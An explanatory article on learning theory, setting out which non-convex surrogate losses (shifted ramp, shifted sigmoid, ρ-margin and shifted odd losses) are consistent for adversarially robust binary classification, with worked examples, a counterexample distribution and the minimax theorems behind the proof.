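# Non-convex surrogate losses that are consistent for adversarially robust classification: ramp, ρ-margin and shifted odd losses

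## What does it mean for a training loss to be consistent under attack?

A classifier assigns a label to an input, such as an image. With many trained classifiers, a change to the input too small for a person to notice is enough to change the label. *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (Awasthi, Frank and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a neural network that misreads a traffic sign because somebody has put a small advertising sticker on it. In adversarially robust classification, a classifier has to correctly label both the original input and every slightly altered version that an attacker could substitute for it.

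Searching directly for the classifier with the fewest such mistakes is NP-hard for most families of classifiers, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist. Training therefore minimises a stand-in that is easier to handle, called a surrogate loss. For ordinary classification, with no attacker, statisticians settled in the early 2000s which surrogates lead to the fewest mistakes, and these include the usual convex ones. (A loss is convex when a straight line between two points of its graph never runs below the graph, which makes the loss much easier to minimise.) Under attack, no convex loss that depends only on the margin, a quantity defined below, keeps that guarantee, but some non-convex losses do. Stating the guarantee precisely requires a few definitions.

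### Scores, margins and errors

In binary classification, the labels are +1 and −1. A classifier is a function f that assigns each input x a real-valued score. The sign of the score is the predicted label, and its size is a rough measure of confidence. The margin is the score multiplied by the true label y, or α = y·f(x). A score of 2.5 gives a margin of 2.5 if the label is +1 and −2.5 if it is −1. The 0-1 error of a classifier is the probability that the sign of its score differs from the label, for an input and label drawn at random from the data distribution.

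In the adversarial setting, an attacker who knows f and the true label may replace x with any point x′ at distance at most ε. These points form a ball around x with perturbation radius ε (written γ in several papers). The robust error at radius ε is the probability that this ball contains at least one point with the wrong predicted label. *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2023) calls this the adversarial classification risk. This risk counts an input with label +1 as a mistake if f(x′) ≤ 0 somewhere in the ball, and an input with label −1 as a mistake if f(x′) > 0 somewhere in the ball. A score of exactly 0 therefore means label −1, a convention on which researchers have disagreed.

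For example, suppose the inputs are real numbers, f(x) = x, and ε = 0.5. An input at 0.3 with label +1 is classified correctly without an attack, so it adds nothing to the 0-1 error. It does add to the robust error, because the attacker can move it to −0.2.

### The worst loss in the ball

A margin loss φ is a loss that depends on the margin alone. The best-known ones are the hinge loss max(0, 1−α), which support vector machines minimise, the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−α)) and the exponential loss e^(−α). None of the three ever rises as the margin grows. Without an attacker, the quantity to minimise is the average of φ(y·f(x)) over the data. With one, each input contributes the worst value that φ takes in its ball:

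sup φ(y·f(x′)), over all x′ within ε of x.

The average of this over the distribution is the surrogate risk. Training that tries to minimise it goes by the name of adversarial training.

For a non-increasing φ the supremum simplifies. Let m be the smallest margin in the ball (strictly, the infimum, since no point need attain it). Every x′ in the ball has margin at least m, so its loss is at most φ(m). If some x′ has margin exactly m, the loss there is φ(m). If the margins only approach m and φ is continuous, the losses approach φ(m). Either way,

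sup φ(y·f(x′)) = φ(inf y·f(x′)).

Awasthi and colleagues state this identity for non-increasing losses, but it also needs one of the two side conditions. For example, let φ equal 1 for margins of 0 and below and 0 for positive margins, and suppose that the margins in the ball are all positive but come arbitrarily close to 0. Then φ(m) = φ(0) = 1, while every point in the ball has loss 0. Frank and Niles-Weed assume that φ is continuous, non-negative and non-increasing, and that it tends to 0 for large margins, so the identity always holds in their setting.

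The attacker's best move therefore does not depend on which of these losses the trainer picked. For an input with label +1, the attacker looks for the lowest score in the ball, and for an input with label −1, the highest. In the example above, the hinge loss of the undisturbed input is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and the worst loss in the ball is 1 − (−0.2) = 1.2.

### Consistency

A classifier's excess risk, whether surrogate risk or robust error, is its risk minus the smallest value that risk can take. We train on a surrogate loss in the hope that reducing the excess surrogate risk also reduces the excess robust error.

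A loss φ is adversarially consistent if, for every data distribution, every minimising sequence of the surrogate risk is also a minimising sequence of the robust error. A minimising sequence is a sequence of classifiers f₁, f₂, … whose excess risk tends to 0. A definition that used exact minimisers would be too weak, because they need not exist. For example, if an input always has the label +1, the exponential loss e^(−α) falls towards 0 as the score α grows, but no finite score attains 0. Training also produces a sequence of classifiers. Setting ε = 0 gives ordinary consistency.

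Both smallest values are taken over all measurable functions, which for practical purposes means any function. Consistency within a restricted set of classifiers, such as the linear ones, is a different property and harder to achieve. The risks are averages over the true distribution, not over a finite sample. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, separate three sources of error: the limited sample, the limited set of functions, and the replacement of the 0-1 loss by a surrogate. Consistency concerns only the last. An inconsistent loss may still do well on a particular dataset, and training with a consistent loss can give poor results if the optimiser never gets near the minimum of the surrogate risk.

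### One input at a time

Without an attacker, a simpler property decides whether a loss is consistent. Fix one input, and let η be the probability that its label is +1. If the classifier gives it the score α, the expected loss there is the conditional risk

C(η, α) = η·φ(α) + (1−η)·φ(−α).

Its infimum over all scores α is C*(η). The second term uses φ(−α) because a score of α gives a margin of −α when the label is −1.

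For the hinge loss the calculation is short. At η = 0.8 and for scores between −1 and 1,

C(0.8, α) = 0.8(1−α) + 0.2(1+α) = 1 − 0.6α,

which falls until α = 1. Beyond that point the first term is 0 and the second keeps growing, so the minimum is C*(0.8) = 0.4, at a score of 1. At η = 0.5 the two slopes cancel, and C(0.5, α) = 1 for every score between −1 and 1.

| Score α | C(0.8, α) | C(0.5, α) |
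|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| −1 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.5 |

Bartlett and colleagues compute C*(η) = 2·min(η, 1−η) for the hinge loss. At η = 0.8, the score that minimizes the expected loss has the sign of the more likely label. At η = 0.5, no score has a lower expected loss than 0. This is harmless without an attacker, because both labels are then equally good guesses, but it is a weakness under attack.

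Calibration is consistency at a single input. It requires that whenever the conditional surrogate risk at that input tends to its minimum, the conditional probability of a mistake also tends to its minimum. For margin losses without an attacker, Bartlett and colleagues state this as the condition that, for every η other than 1/2, the lowest value of C among scores with the wrong sign, including 0, must be strictly higher than C*(η). The hinge loss satisfies this at η = 0.8, where the lowest value of C among scores that are not positive is 1.0 and C*(η) is 0.4.

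Without an attacker, it is enough to check single inputs. The surrogate risk is the average of C(η(x), f(x)) over x, where η(x) is the probability of the label +1 at x, and the term for x depends on f only through f(x). If f can be any function, we can choose each score separately, so the smallest possible risk is the average of C*(η(x)). The excess surrogate risk is then the average of the nonnegative gaps C(η(x), f(x)) − C*(η(x)). If this average tends to 0, the gaps become small except on a set of inputs whose probability tends to 0.

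For the hinge loss, this argument is nearly a complete proof of consistency. If f gives x a score of the wrong sign, the expected hinge loss at x is at least 1, so the gap is at least 1 − 2·min(η, 1−η) = |2η − 1|. The extra probability of a mistake at x is also |2η − 1|. At η = 0.8, for example, the extra probability is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and the hinge gap is at least 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6. Averaging over x shows that the excess 0-1 error is at most the excess hinge risk, so it goes to zero whenever the excess hinge risk does.

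Bartlett and colleagues prove that a non-negative margin loss is consistent exactly when it is calibrated. Consistency immediately implies calibration, because if φ is not calibrated at some η, a distribution that puts all its weight on one input with that η has a minimising sequence with the wrong sign.

### The classical test for convex losses

Bartlett and colleagues show that a convex margin loss φ is calibrated, and hence consistent when there is no attacker, if and only if it is differentiable at 0 and φ′(0) < 0.

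To see why this suffices, take the slope of C(η, α) in α at α = 0, which is η·φ′(0) − (1−η)·φ′(0) = (2η−1)·φ′(0). If η is above 1/2 and φ′(0) is negative, the slope is negative, so a small positive score gives a smaller C than a score of 0. Since C is convex in α, no negative score gives a smaller C than 0 does. Every score of the wrong sign therefore gives a strictly larger C than some score of the right sign. The same argument works for η below 1/2 with the signs reversed. The hinge, squared hinge, logistic and exponential losses all satisfy the condition.

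A convex loss can be inconsistent if it is not differentiable at 0. Bartlett and colleagues give the example of a loss equal to e^(−2α) for α ≤ 0 and e^(−α) for α > 0. It is strictly convex and decreasing, but its slope at 0 is −2 on the left and −1 on the right. If the label is +1 with probability 0.4, the slope of the conditional risk at 0 is −0.8 + 0.6 = −0.2 on the left and −0.4 + 1.2 = 0.8 on the right, so the risk has its minimum, 1, at exactly 0. The conditional risk of the scores 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … tends to this minimum, but each score predicts +1 and is wrong with probability 0.6 instead of 0.4. Checking only the exact minimiser would miss this failure if a score of 0 stands for −1, because the minimiser then predicts the right label.

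The derivative test applies only to convex losses. Some non-convex losses, such as the sigmoid loss, are also consistent when there is no attacker. Bartlett and colleagues check the sigmoid loss directly from the definition of calibration.

### Why the argument fails under attack

Under attack, the loss at x depends on the values of f throughout the ε-ball around x. Each value f(x′) can therefore affect the loss at every input within ε of x′. These inputs may have different labels, so we can no longer choose the score at each input separately.

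For example, suppose the input 0 always has the label +1 and the input 1 always has the label −1, each input has probability 1/2, and ε = 0.6. Considering only the input 0, a classifier that gives the score 1 throughout the ball around it makes no robust mistake and has hinge loss 0. The score −1 does the same for the input 1. But the two balls overlap between 0.4 and 0.6, and f has only one value at 0.5. If that value is positive, the attacker can cause a mistake by moving the input 1 to 0.5. If it is zero or negative, the attacker can do the same with the input 0. Every classifier therefore has a robust error of at least 1/2, although the average of the two separate minima is 0.

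The hinge loss behaves in the same way. If s = f(0.5), the worst losses at the two inputs are at least 1 − s and 1 + s, so the surrogate risk is at least 1, even though the separate minima are again 0. Without an attacker, a minimising sequence had to come close to the separate minimum at almost every input, and the earlier proof then applied calibration. That proof fails here because calibration constrains only classifiers that nearly reach the minimum at an input, and no classifier comes close to both minima at once.

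Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* that the attacker does not change the minimum conditional risk at a single input. If a classifier's score is constant over the whole ball, the attacker gains nothing by moving the input, so the minimum is still C*(η). Calibration under attack can therefore still be defined at a single input, though the score may now vary over the ball. It is still necessary for consistency, because the definition of consistency includes distributions concentrated on one input. Whether it is also sufficient needs a separate proof.

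*Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (Bao, Scott and Sugiyama, 2020) studied linear classifiers and originally stated that a calibrated surrogate is always consistent. Awasthi and colleagues found a counterexample, and Bao and colleagues withdrew the statement in a corrigendum that kept their calibration results, with some changes. The statement lacked a condition called minimizability, which roughly means that a single classifier can come arbitrarily close to each input's separate minimum at all inputs at once. *A Finer Calibration Analysis for Adversarial Robustness* (Awasthi, Mao and colleagues, 2021) traces this condition to a 2007 paper by Ingo Steinwart. It holds for ordinary classification over all measurable functions but in general fails under attack, as it does with the two inputs above.

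The same paper also resolves a second ambiguity, which concerns the tolerance in the definition of calibration. The tolerance is how close to its minimum the surrogate must be to guarantee that the probability of a mistake is within a given distance of its own minimum. Some definitions require one tolerance for all inputs and all values of η, which is called uniform calibration, while others let it vary. The two versions are equivalent for continuous margin losses without an attacker. Under attack, the weaker version is better for negative results because a loss that fails it also fails the uniform version.

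### What a score of exactly zero counts as

A score of 0 has no sign, so every definition of error needs a rule for it. Bartlett and colleagues count it as a prediction of −1 and note that the choice doesn't matter as long as one is made. Meunier and colleagues count it as +1. Under either rule, a score of 0 is right for one label and wrong for the other.

A third rule counts a score of 0 as a mistake whatever the label, so an error occurs whenever y·f(x) ≤ 0. Awasthi and colleagues use this rule with and without an attacker. Bao and colleagues treat a score of 0 as a prediction of +1 in their plain 0-1 loss, but as a mistake for either label in their robust loss.

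Meunier and colleagues object that this third rule is unfit for studying consistency. Their counterexample has no attacker and puts all the probability on the input 0, with the labels +1 and −1 equally likely. A classifier that gives this input the score α has surrogate risk ½φ(α) + ½φ(−α). For a convex φ this is at least φ(0), so α = 0 minimises it, and a constant sequence of the classifier that scores every input 0 is a minimising sequence. Under the third rule this classifier has error 1, because it is wrong for both labels, while any classifier with a non-zero score at that input has error 1/2. No convex margin loss would then be consistent even without an attacker, which contradicts the classical theorem that the hinge and logistic losses are consistent.

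The objection is right about the ordinary 0-1 error, and it is a good reason to distrust any proof of inconsistency that relies only on a classifier that is 0 everywhere. The choice of rule matters less under attack. The rules disagree about an input only when its ball contains a score of exactly 0 and no score with the strictly wrong sign. For a linear classifier f(x) = w·x with a weight vector w of length 1, the smallest margin in the ball is the margin at x minus ε, so the rules disagree only on inputs whose margin is exactly ε, which have probability zero in most distributions. The disagreement is largest for classifiers that are flat at 0. Some of the negative theorems of Awasthi, Mao and colleagues assume a classifier with score 0 at some input, and their proofs may well depend partly on the rule. The conclusion about convex losses does not depend on the rule, because Meunier and colleagues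 reach it with 0 counted as +1, by letting the scores shrink towards 0 while they take both signs inside the ball.

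## Which non-convex losses pass the test at zero margin?

Convex margin losses are not adversarially consistent because, at an input where both classes are equally likely, no score has a lower expected loss than a score of 0, so training doesn't push scores away from 0. With a non-convex loss, some other score can have a lower expected loss at such an input. Frank and Niles-Weed proved that, for losses that never rise as the margin grows, this property is necessary and sufficient for adversarial consistency. To check such a loss, it is therefore enough to compare its expected loss at a score of 0 with the infimum over all scores when the classes are equally likely.

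### Ramps, sigmoids and shifts

Most of the known losses that pass are modified versions of the sigmoid and ramp losses, which do not. The sigmoid loss at margin α is 1/(1 + e^α). It falls smoothly from nearly 1 at very negative margins to nearly 0 at very positive ones, and equals 1/2 at margin 0. The ramp loss is (1−α)/2 clipped to the interval from 0 to 1, so it falls in a straight line from 1 at margin −1 to 0 at margin 1 and is constant outside that range. Neither loss exceeds 1, whereas the hinge and logistic losses grow without limit as the margin becomes more negative.

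Shifting a loss means replacing α by α − τ, for some τ above 0, which moves the whole graph to the right by τ:

shifted sigmoid loss = 1/(1 + e^(α−τ))

shifted ramp loss = (1 − α + τ)/2, clipped to the interval from 0 to 1.

After the shift, a prediction needs a margin of τ, and not just of 0, to bring its loss down to 1/2.

The ρ-margin loss is 1 − α/ρ, again clipped between 0 and 1, for some ρ above 0. The loss is 1 for every wrong prediction, 0 for a right prediction with a margin of at least ρ, and in between for a right prediction with a smaller margin.

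Meunier and colleagues proposed a family that contains all three of these losses, the shifted odd losses. A function ψ is odd if ψ(−u) = −ψ(u) for every u. A shifted odd loss has the form

φ(α) = λ + ψ(α − τ),

where τ is above 0 and ψ is a continuous, odd, non-increasing function that never goes below −λ and falls strictly near 0. For the shifted sigmoid loss, λ is 1/2 and ψ(u) is 1/(1 + e^u) − 1/2. The ρ-margin loss does not look shifted, but it is. Take λ = 1/2, τ = ρ/2, and let ψ(u) be −u/ρ clipped to the interval from −1/2 to 1/2. On the sloping part this gives

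1/2 − (α − ρ/2)/ρ = 1 − α/ρ,

as it should. The ρ-margin loss is thus a ramp of width ρ, shifted just far enough that it starts to fall at margin 0. With ρ = 2 it is exactly the ramp loss shifted by 1.

Bao and colleagues use "ramp loss" for both the unshifted loss and its shifted versions. They show that, for linear classifiers, it is calibrated with a suitable shift but not without one, so a claim that the ramp loss is consistent under attack may hold only for a shifted version. Meunier and colleagues call 1/(1 + e^(α−τ)) the shifted logistic loss, although the usual logistic loss is convex and fails with or without a shift. They also print the ramp loss as max(1−α, 0) + max(1+α, 0). This must be a slip, because the sum is convex and has the same value at α and −α, so it would penalize a right prediction as much as a wrong one. They probably meant max(1−α, 0) − max(−1−α, 0), which is twice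 the clipped ramp.

### The condition

When both labels are equally likely, the conditional risk of a score α is C(1/2, α) = ½φ(α) + ½φ(−α). At α = 0 the risk is φ(0), so the infimum C*(1/2) over all scores is at most φ(0).

The theorem of Frank and Niles-Weed is that a loss that is continuous, non-increasing and tends to 0 for large margins is adversarially consistent if and only if

C*(1/2) < φ(0).

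The inputs are vectors of any dimension, and the attacker's distance may come from any norm. The perturbation radius does not appear in the condition, so a loss that passes does so for every ε. (This holds when the classifier can be any function. Among linear classifiers, whether a loss is calibrated can depend on the radius.)

The condition means that for some α, the straight line between the points on the loss's graph at −α and α passes below the graph at 0. This never happens for a convex function, so convex losses fail. For them, ½φ(α) + ½φ(−α) is at least φ(0) for every α, which gives C*(1/2) = φ(0). A loss passes if a single pair of opposite margins meets the condition, even if the loss is unbounded. For example, the ρ-margin loss with ρ = 1 can be modified to increase by 1 for each unit the margin falls below −10. The modified loss is unbounded, but its average at margins −1 and 1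 is still 1/2, which is less than φ(0) = 1, so it passes.

The last of the three assumptions, that the loss tends to 0 for large margins, is mild. Adding a constant to a loss does not change the excess risks, so any non-increasing loss that is bounded below can be shifted until it tends to 0. The monotonicity assumption is needed. The function 1/(1 + α²) is continuous and tends to 0 for large margins, and it has C*(1/2) = 0 and φ(0) = 1, so it would pass the test. But it has the same value at α and −α. If every input has the label +1, the scores −1, −2, −3, … drive the surrogate risk to its infimum while every prediction is wrong. The squared loss (1−α)² also falls outside the theorem, since it rises again beyond a margin of 1. It still fails, because Meunier and colleagues showed, without assuming monotonicity, that no convex margin loss is calibrated under attack.

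The corresponding condition without an attacker is almost the same. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) shows that a loss satisfying the assumptions above is consistent in the ordinary sense exactly when C*(η) < φ(0) for every η other than 1/2. The loss from the previous section that is e^(−2α) up to margin 0 and e^(−α) beyond it fails this condition at η = 0.4, where C*(0.4) and φ(0) are both 1. Under attack, the inequality must also hold at η = 1/2. Checking that one point is enough, because C*(η) is largest there. For each fixed score, C(η, α) is a linear function of η, so the infimum C*(η) is concave, and it has the same value at η and 1−η. Every loss that passes under attack is therefore also consistent without one.

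### A distribution on which every failing loss goes wrong

One half of the theorem has a short proof, which Frank and Niles-Weed adapted from Meunier and colleagues. Let each label have probability 1/2, and let the inputs of both classes be uniformly distributed on the ball of radius R around the origin. The input then carries no information about the label, so η is 1/2 everywhere. Let ε = 2R. Any two points of the ball are at most 2R apart, so the attacker can move any input to any other point in it.

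For each n ≥ 1, let f_n be the classifier with score 1/n at the centre of the ball and −1/n everywhere else. If the label is +1, the attacker moves the input to any point other than the centre, where the score is −1/n. If the label is −1, the attacker moves it to the centre, where the score is 1/n. Either way the margin is −1/n, so the robust error of f_n is 1 and its surrogate risk is φ(−1/n).

The lowest possible robust error here is 1/2. Every classifier's robust error is at least its ordinary error, which is 1/2 because the labels are a coin flip, and a classifier with a score of 1 everywhere has a robust error of exactly 1/2. Similarly, the surrogate risk cannot be below C*(1/2), and classifiers with a constant score come as close to C*(1/2) as we like.

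Suppose φ fails the test, so C*(1/2) = φ(0). Since φ is continuous, φ(−1/n) tends to φ(0) as n grows. The surrogate risk of f_n therefore tends to its optimum, while the robust error of f_n stays at 1, twice the optimal value. The sequence (f_n) thus minimises the surrogate risk but not the robust error, so φ is not adversarially consistent.

With the hinge loss, the risk of f_n is 1 + 1/n, which approaches the optimum of 1 as n grows. With the ρ-margin loss and ρ = 1, a margin of −1/n gives a loss of 1, so f_n has a risk of 1 for every n. The optimum is 1/2, which the constant score 1 achieves. The f_n are therefore not a minimising sequence for the ρ-margin loss, and the example does not show that this loss is inconsistent.

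The scores in this example are never exactly 0, so the rule for counting a score of 0 does not matter. A classifier that scores 0 everywhere minimises the hinge risk here, and if 0 counts as −1, it also has the optimal robust error of 1/2, so checking only this exact minimiser would again miss the problem. Frank and Niles-Weed stress this difference from ordinary classification, where it is enough to check that every minimiser of the surrogate risk, with infinite scores allowed, also minimises the error.

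The same failure occurs without the spike at the centre, whenever the scores are close enough to 0 and take both signs within the attacker's reach. For example, a linear classifier can score each input by its first coordinate divided by n. The attacker can shift that coordinate by 2R in either direction, which can change the sign of the score for any input in the ball, so the robust error is again 1. Every score within reach is at most 3R/n from 0, so the hinge risk is at most 1 + 3R/n and tends to 1 as n grows.

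It is unclear how much the example matters in practice. Frank restates it with a ball of radius ε and reasonably calls the distribution "fairly atypical", since the two classes coincide completely and no classifier does better than guessing. A loss that fails the test may still work on other distributions, and *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) works out when this happens.

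### Which losses pass

The test compares φ(0) with C*(1/2), and a loss fails when they are equal. In the example, φ(0) is the limit of the surrogate risk of f_n, and C*(1/2) is the optimum. The table also lists the scores that reach C*(1/2).

| Loss | φ(0) | C*(1/2) | Scores with the lowest expected loss at even odds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | all from −1 to 1 | fails |
| Logistic | ln 2 ≈ 0.693 | ln 2 ≈ 0.693 | only 0 | fails |
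| Sigmoid | 0.5 | 0.5 | every score | fails |
| Ramp, unshifted | 0.5 | 0.5 | every score | fails |
| Shifted sigmoid, τ = 1 | 0.731 | 0.5 | no finite score | passes |
| Shifted ramp, τ = 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.5 or more, −1.5 or less | passes |
| ρ-margin, ρ = 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 or more, −1 or less | passes |

The sigmoid and ramp losses fail for a different reason from the convex ones. For an odd loss without a shift, φ(α) + φ(−α) is the same for every α, so when both labels are equally likely, every score has the same expected loss and a score of 0 is no worse than any other. Bao and colleagues point out that losses with this symmetry are known to be robust to random errors in the training labels. The same symmetry makes these losses unsuitable against an attacker, and the shift removes it.

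When both labels are equally likely, shifting the loss makes the average loss lower at a large score than at a score of 0. For the shifted sigmoid with τ = 1, the loss at a score of 0 is 0.731 for either label. At a score of 4, it is 0.047 if the label is +1 and 0.993 if it is −1, which averages 0.520. Larger scores bring the average closer to 0.5, though no finite score reaches it. The hinge loss does not have this property because it is unbounded. At a score of 4, its loss is 0 for one label and 5 for the other, and the average of 2.5 is higher than its loss of 1 at a score of 0.

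The same argument works for every shifted odd loss. Because ψ is odd,

½φ(α) + ½φ(−α) = λ + ½(ψ(α−τ) − ψ(α+τ)).

Since ψ is non-increasing, the bracket is never negative, so the expected loss is at least λ. As α grows, ψ(α−τ) and ψ(α+τ) approach the same limit, so the bracket tends to 0 and the expected loss tends to λ. Hence C*(1/2) = λ. Also, φ(0) = λ + ψ(−τ) = λ − ψ(τ), and ψ(τ) is negative because ψ(0) = 0 and ψ is strictly decreasing near 0. So φ(0) is larger than λ, and the loss passes.

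Any positive shift τ is enough to pass the test, but the difference between φ(0) and C*(1/2) depends on τ. For the shifted sigmoid it is 0.025 at τ = 0.1, 0.231 at τ = 1 and 0.453 at τ = 3. For the shifted ramp it is τ/2 until τ reaches 1, and 1/2 from there on. The surrogate risk controls the robust error more tightly when the difference is larger. For the ρ-margin loss the difference is 1/2 for every ρ. When the classifier can be any function, ρ has no effect, because the ρ-margin loss of a score f is the 1-margin loss of the score f/ρ.

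The direction of the shift matters too. Shifting the sigmoid left by 1 lowers φ(0) to 0.269, while very large scores still give an average loss of 0.5. A score of 0 is then the best choice at even odds, so the loss fails the test. Shifting a convex loss in either direction does not help, because the shifted loss is still convex.

A loss can also pass without being a shifted odd loss. Bao and colleagues study a modified squared loss, which is max(0, 1−α)² capped at 1. It equals 1 for all margins up to 0, then falls along a curve to 0 at margin 1. The curve lacks the symmetry of an odd function, but the loss passes with no shift because φ(0) is 1, while the average of φ(−1) and φ(1) is 1/2. It still passes after a small shift to the left, which lowers φ(0). A shift by b makes φ(0) equal to (1−b)², which stays above 1/2 as long as b is less than about 0.29.

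### From calibration to consistency

Meunier and colleagues first found the condition in 2022, but for calibration. They showed that if a continuous margin loss is calibrated under attack, it must also be calibrated without an attacker, and 0 must not minimise ½φ(α) + ½φ(−α). This expression equals φ(0) at α = 0, so the second requirement is equivalent to C*(1/2) < φ(0). Their proof puts all the probability on one input, with both labels equally likely, and gives that input a score of −1/n and all other points a score of 1/n. Frank and Niles-Weed's version spreads the probability over a ball, which shows that the failure is not limited to distributions concentrated on single points.

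Conversely, Meunier and colleagues showed that the two requirements are sufficient for calibration if the loss is non-increasing, and strictly decreasing near margin 0. From this they concluded that every shifted odd loss is calibrated under attack. This does not fully follow, because the ρ-margin loss is flat to the left of 0 and so does not meet the condition. Their proof for shifted odd losses also assumes that ψ is strictly decreasing everywhere, which is true of the sigmoid but not of the ramp. The conclusion is still correct, because the later theorem does not require strict decrease, and a loss that is consistent under attack is also calibrated under attack.

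They came fairly close to proving consistency but left it open. For odd losses, shifted or not, rescaled to run from 1 down to 0, they proved that the smallest possible surrogate risk under attack equals the smallest possible robust error. They also proved that the error of any sequence that minimises the surrogate risk approaches the lowest possible value in a game where the attacker moves first. In that game, the attacker moves the data in the most damaging way, and the classifier only has to be right on the moved data.

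Neither result can be enough, because both also hold for the unshifted sigmoid loss, which fails the test. In the uniform ball example, the two classes already coincide, so the attacker in this game gains nothing by moving points, and f_n, which predicts −1 everywhere except at one point, has the optimal error of 1/2 on the data. Its robust error is still 1. Meunier and colleagues suspected that the shift was what was missing from their argument, since it would force the scores towards plus or minus infinity around the data, but wrote that they had not managed to prove this.

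Frank and Niles-Weed proved the conjecture about shifted odd losses in 2023. To their knowledge, nobody had previously shown any loss to be consistent under attack. Their condition is both necessary and sufficient, so it also determines which other continuous, non-increasing losses that tend to 0 are consistent.

### How passing keeps scores away from 0

The condition refers only to inputs with even odds, but its effect extends to all others. Frank and Niles-Weed show that C*(1/2) < φ(0) holds exactly when there is a distance a > 0 such that, for every η, no score closer to 0 than a minimises C(η, α). To see why, split the conditional risk into two parts:

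C(η, α) = (η − ½)(φ(α) − φ(−α)) + ½(φ(α) + φ(−α)).

The second part is the expected loss at even odds. Let a be the smallest non-negative score that minimises it, which may be infinite, as for the shifted sigmoid. If the loss passes the test, a is positive. Suppose η is above 1/2. The first part never rises as α grows, so at any score strictly between −a and a it is at least as large as at a, and the second part is strictly larger. The conditional risk is therefore higher at such a score than at a, so no score between −a and a is a minimiser. For η below 1/2, the same argument applies with −a in place of a.

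The best score has to jump across the gap as η passes through 1/2. For the ρ-margin loss, it is at least ρ when the label +1 is more likely and at most −ρ when −1 is. For the shifted sigmoid, it jumps from minus infinity to plus infinity. For the logistic loss, by contrast, the best score is ln(η/(1−η)), which passes smoothly through 0. It is 0.41 at η = 0.6, 0.04 at η = 0.51 and 0 at η = 1/2.

The hinge loss is an intermediate case. Its best score is 1 when 1/2 < η < 1 and −1 when 0 < η < 1/2, which leaves a gap between −1 and 1. But the excess expected loss of a score in that gap shrinks to zero as η approaches 1/2. At η = 0.51, a score of 0 has an expected hinge loss of 1, and the minimum is 0.98. With the ρ-margin loss and ρ = 1, a score of 0 also has an expected loss of 1, but the minimum is 0.49.

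Frank and Niles-Weed show that, for a loss that passes, there is an interval around 0 in which every score has an expected loss at least some fixed δ > 0 above the minimum. The same interval and δ work for all η. For the ρ-margin loss with ρ = 1, we can take the scores from −1/2 to 1/2 and δ = 1/4. A score of 1/2 attains this bound when η = 1/2, where its expected loss is 0.75 and the minimum is 0.5.

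## Why does passing that test guarantee consistency?

For a loss that passes the test, scores near 0 are clearly worse than the best score at every input. This does not yet prove consistency, because under attack there may be no classifier that comes close to each input's own minimum. Frank and Niles-Weed therefore fix the attack before choosing the classifier. Once the attacker has moved the data, the problem is ordinary classification on the moved data, where inputs can again be checked one at a time. The proof has to show that this change of order does not change the minimal risk, and then that a nearly minimal surrogate risk implies a nearly minimal robust error.

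### Moving distributions instead of points

The data distribution has two parts, P₁ for the inputs with label +1 and P₀ for those with label −1. Each has total mass equal to the probability of its label. Until now the attacker has responded to a classifier by moving each input to the worst point in its ball. We can also describe an attack without mentioning a classifier, as a pair of new distributions P₁′ and P₀′ that the attacker makes from P₁ and P₀ by moving no mass further than ε.

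The ∞-Wasserstein distance expresses this limit. Each way of moving the mass of one distribution onto another has a maximum distance that any mass travels, and the ∞-Wasserstein distance is the smallest of these maximums. The distributions within ∞-Wasserstein distance ε of P₁ are therefore exactly those that the attacker can turn P₁ into. Other Wasserstein distances average how far the mass moves, so limiting them instead would let an attacker move a few inputs very far as long as most inputs stayed where they were.

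In the earlier example, the input 0 always has the label +1, the input 1 always has the label −1, each has probability 1/2, and ε = 0.6. P₁ is a mass of 1/2 at 0, which the attacker can spread in any way between −0.6 and 0.6. The attacker can likewise spread the mass at 1 between 0.4 and 1.6. If the attacker moves both masses to 0.5, the input gives no information about the label, and every classifier is wrong half the time. With ε = 0.4, the two ranges do not overlap, so the attacker cannot hide the label.

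For any classifier and any allowed attack, the adversarial surrogate risk is at least the ordinary surrogate risk on the moved data. If the attack moves mass from x to x′, then x′ lies in the ball around x, so the loss at x′ is at most the worst loss in that ball. The same holds for errors. *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2022) shows that the average of the worst loss in each ball equals the supremum of the average loss over all distributions the attacker can reach.

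### The two minimax theorems

Suppose the attacker must choose P₁′ and P₀′ before anyone chooses a classifier. Let η′(x) be the fraction of the mass at x after the move that has label +1. As in any ordinary classification problem, the smallest possible error on the moved data is the average of min(η′, 1−η′). By the inequality above, every classifier's robust error is at least this large, whichever attack we pick. The smallest robust error is therefore at least as large as the largest error that an attacker who moves first can force.

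The first minimax theorem turns this inequality into an equality:

smallest robust error = largest, over all allowed attacks, of the smallest ordinary error on the moved data.

In the example, both sides equal 1/2. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, were the first to prove a theorem of this kind. They treat the classifier and the attacker as opponents in a zero-sum game and show that it has a pure Nash equilibrium, which is a fixed classifier and a fixed attack that are each a best reply to the other, so neither player gains by moving second. For vectors, their theorem assumed that the two class distributions have densities, which excludes the two-input example. Frank and Niles-Weed later removed this assumption.

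The second theorem is the same statement for a surrogate loss, and Frank and Niles-Weed proved it:

smallest surrogate risk under attack = largest, over all allowed attacks, of the average of C*(η′).

Some attack, P₁* and P₀*, always achieves the maximum on the right, and we call it optimal. In the example, moving both masses to 0.5 is optimal, and the value for the hinge loss is C*(1/2) = 1, which matches the lower bound found earlier from f(0.5). Minimax theorems usually require convexity in the quantity that one side minimises. This one requires only that the loss is non-negative, is non-increasing, tends to 0 for large margins and satisfies a weak form of continuity, so it covers both convex and ramp-like losses.

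The first theorem follows from the second, applied to the ρ-margin loss. For this loss C*(η) is min(η, 1−η), so the two theorems have the same right-hand side. The ρ-margin loss is also never smaller than the 0-1 loss, so its smallest risk under attack is at least the smallest robust error. By the second theorem, the right-hand side is therefore at least the smallest robust error, and the easy inequality gives the opposite direction.

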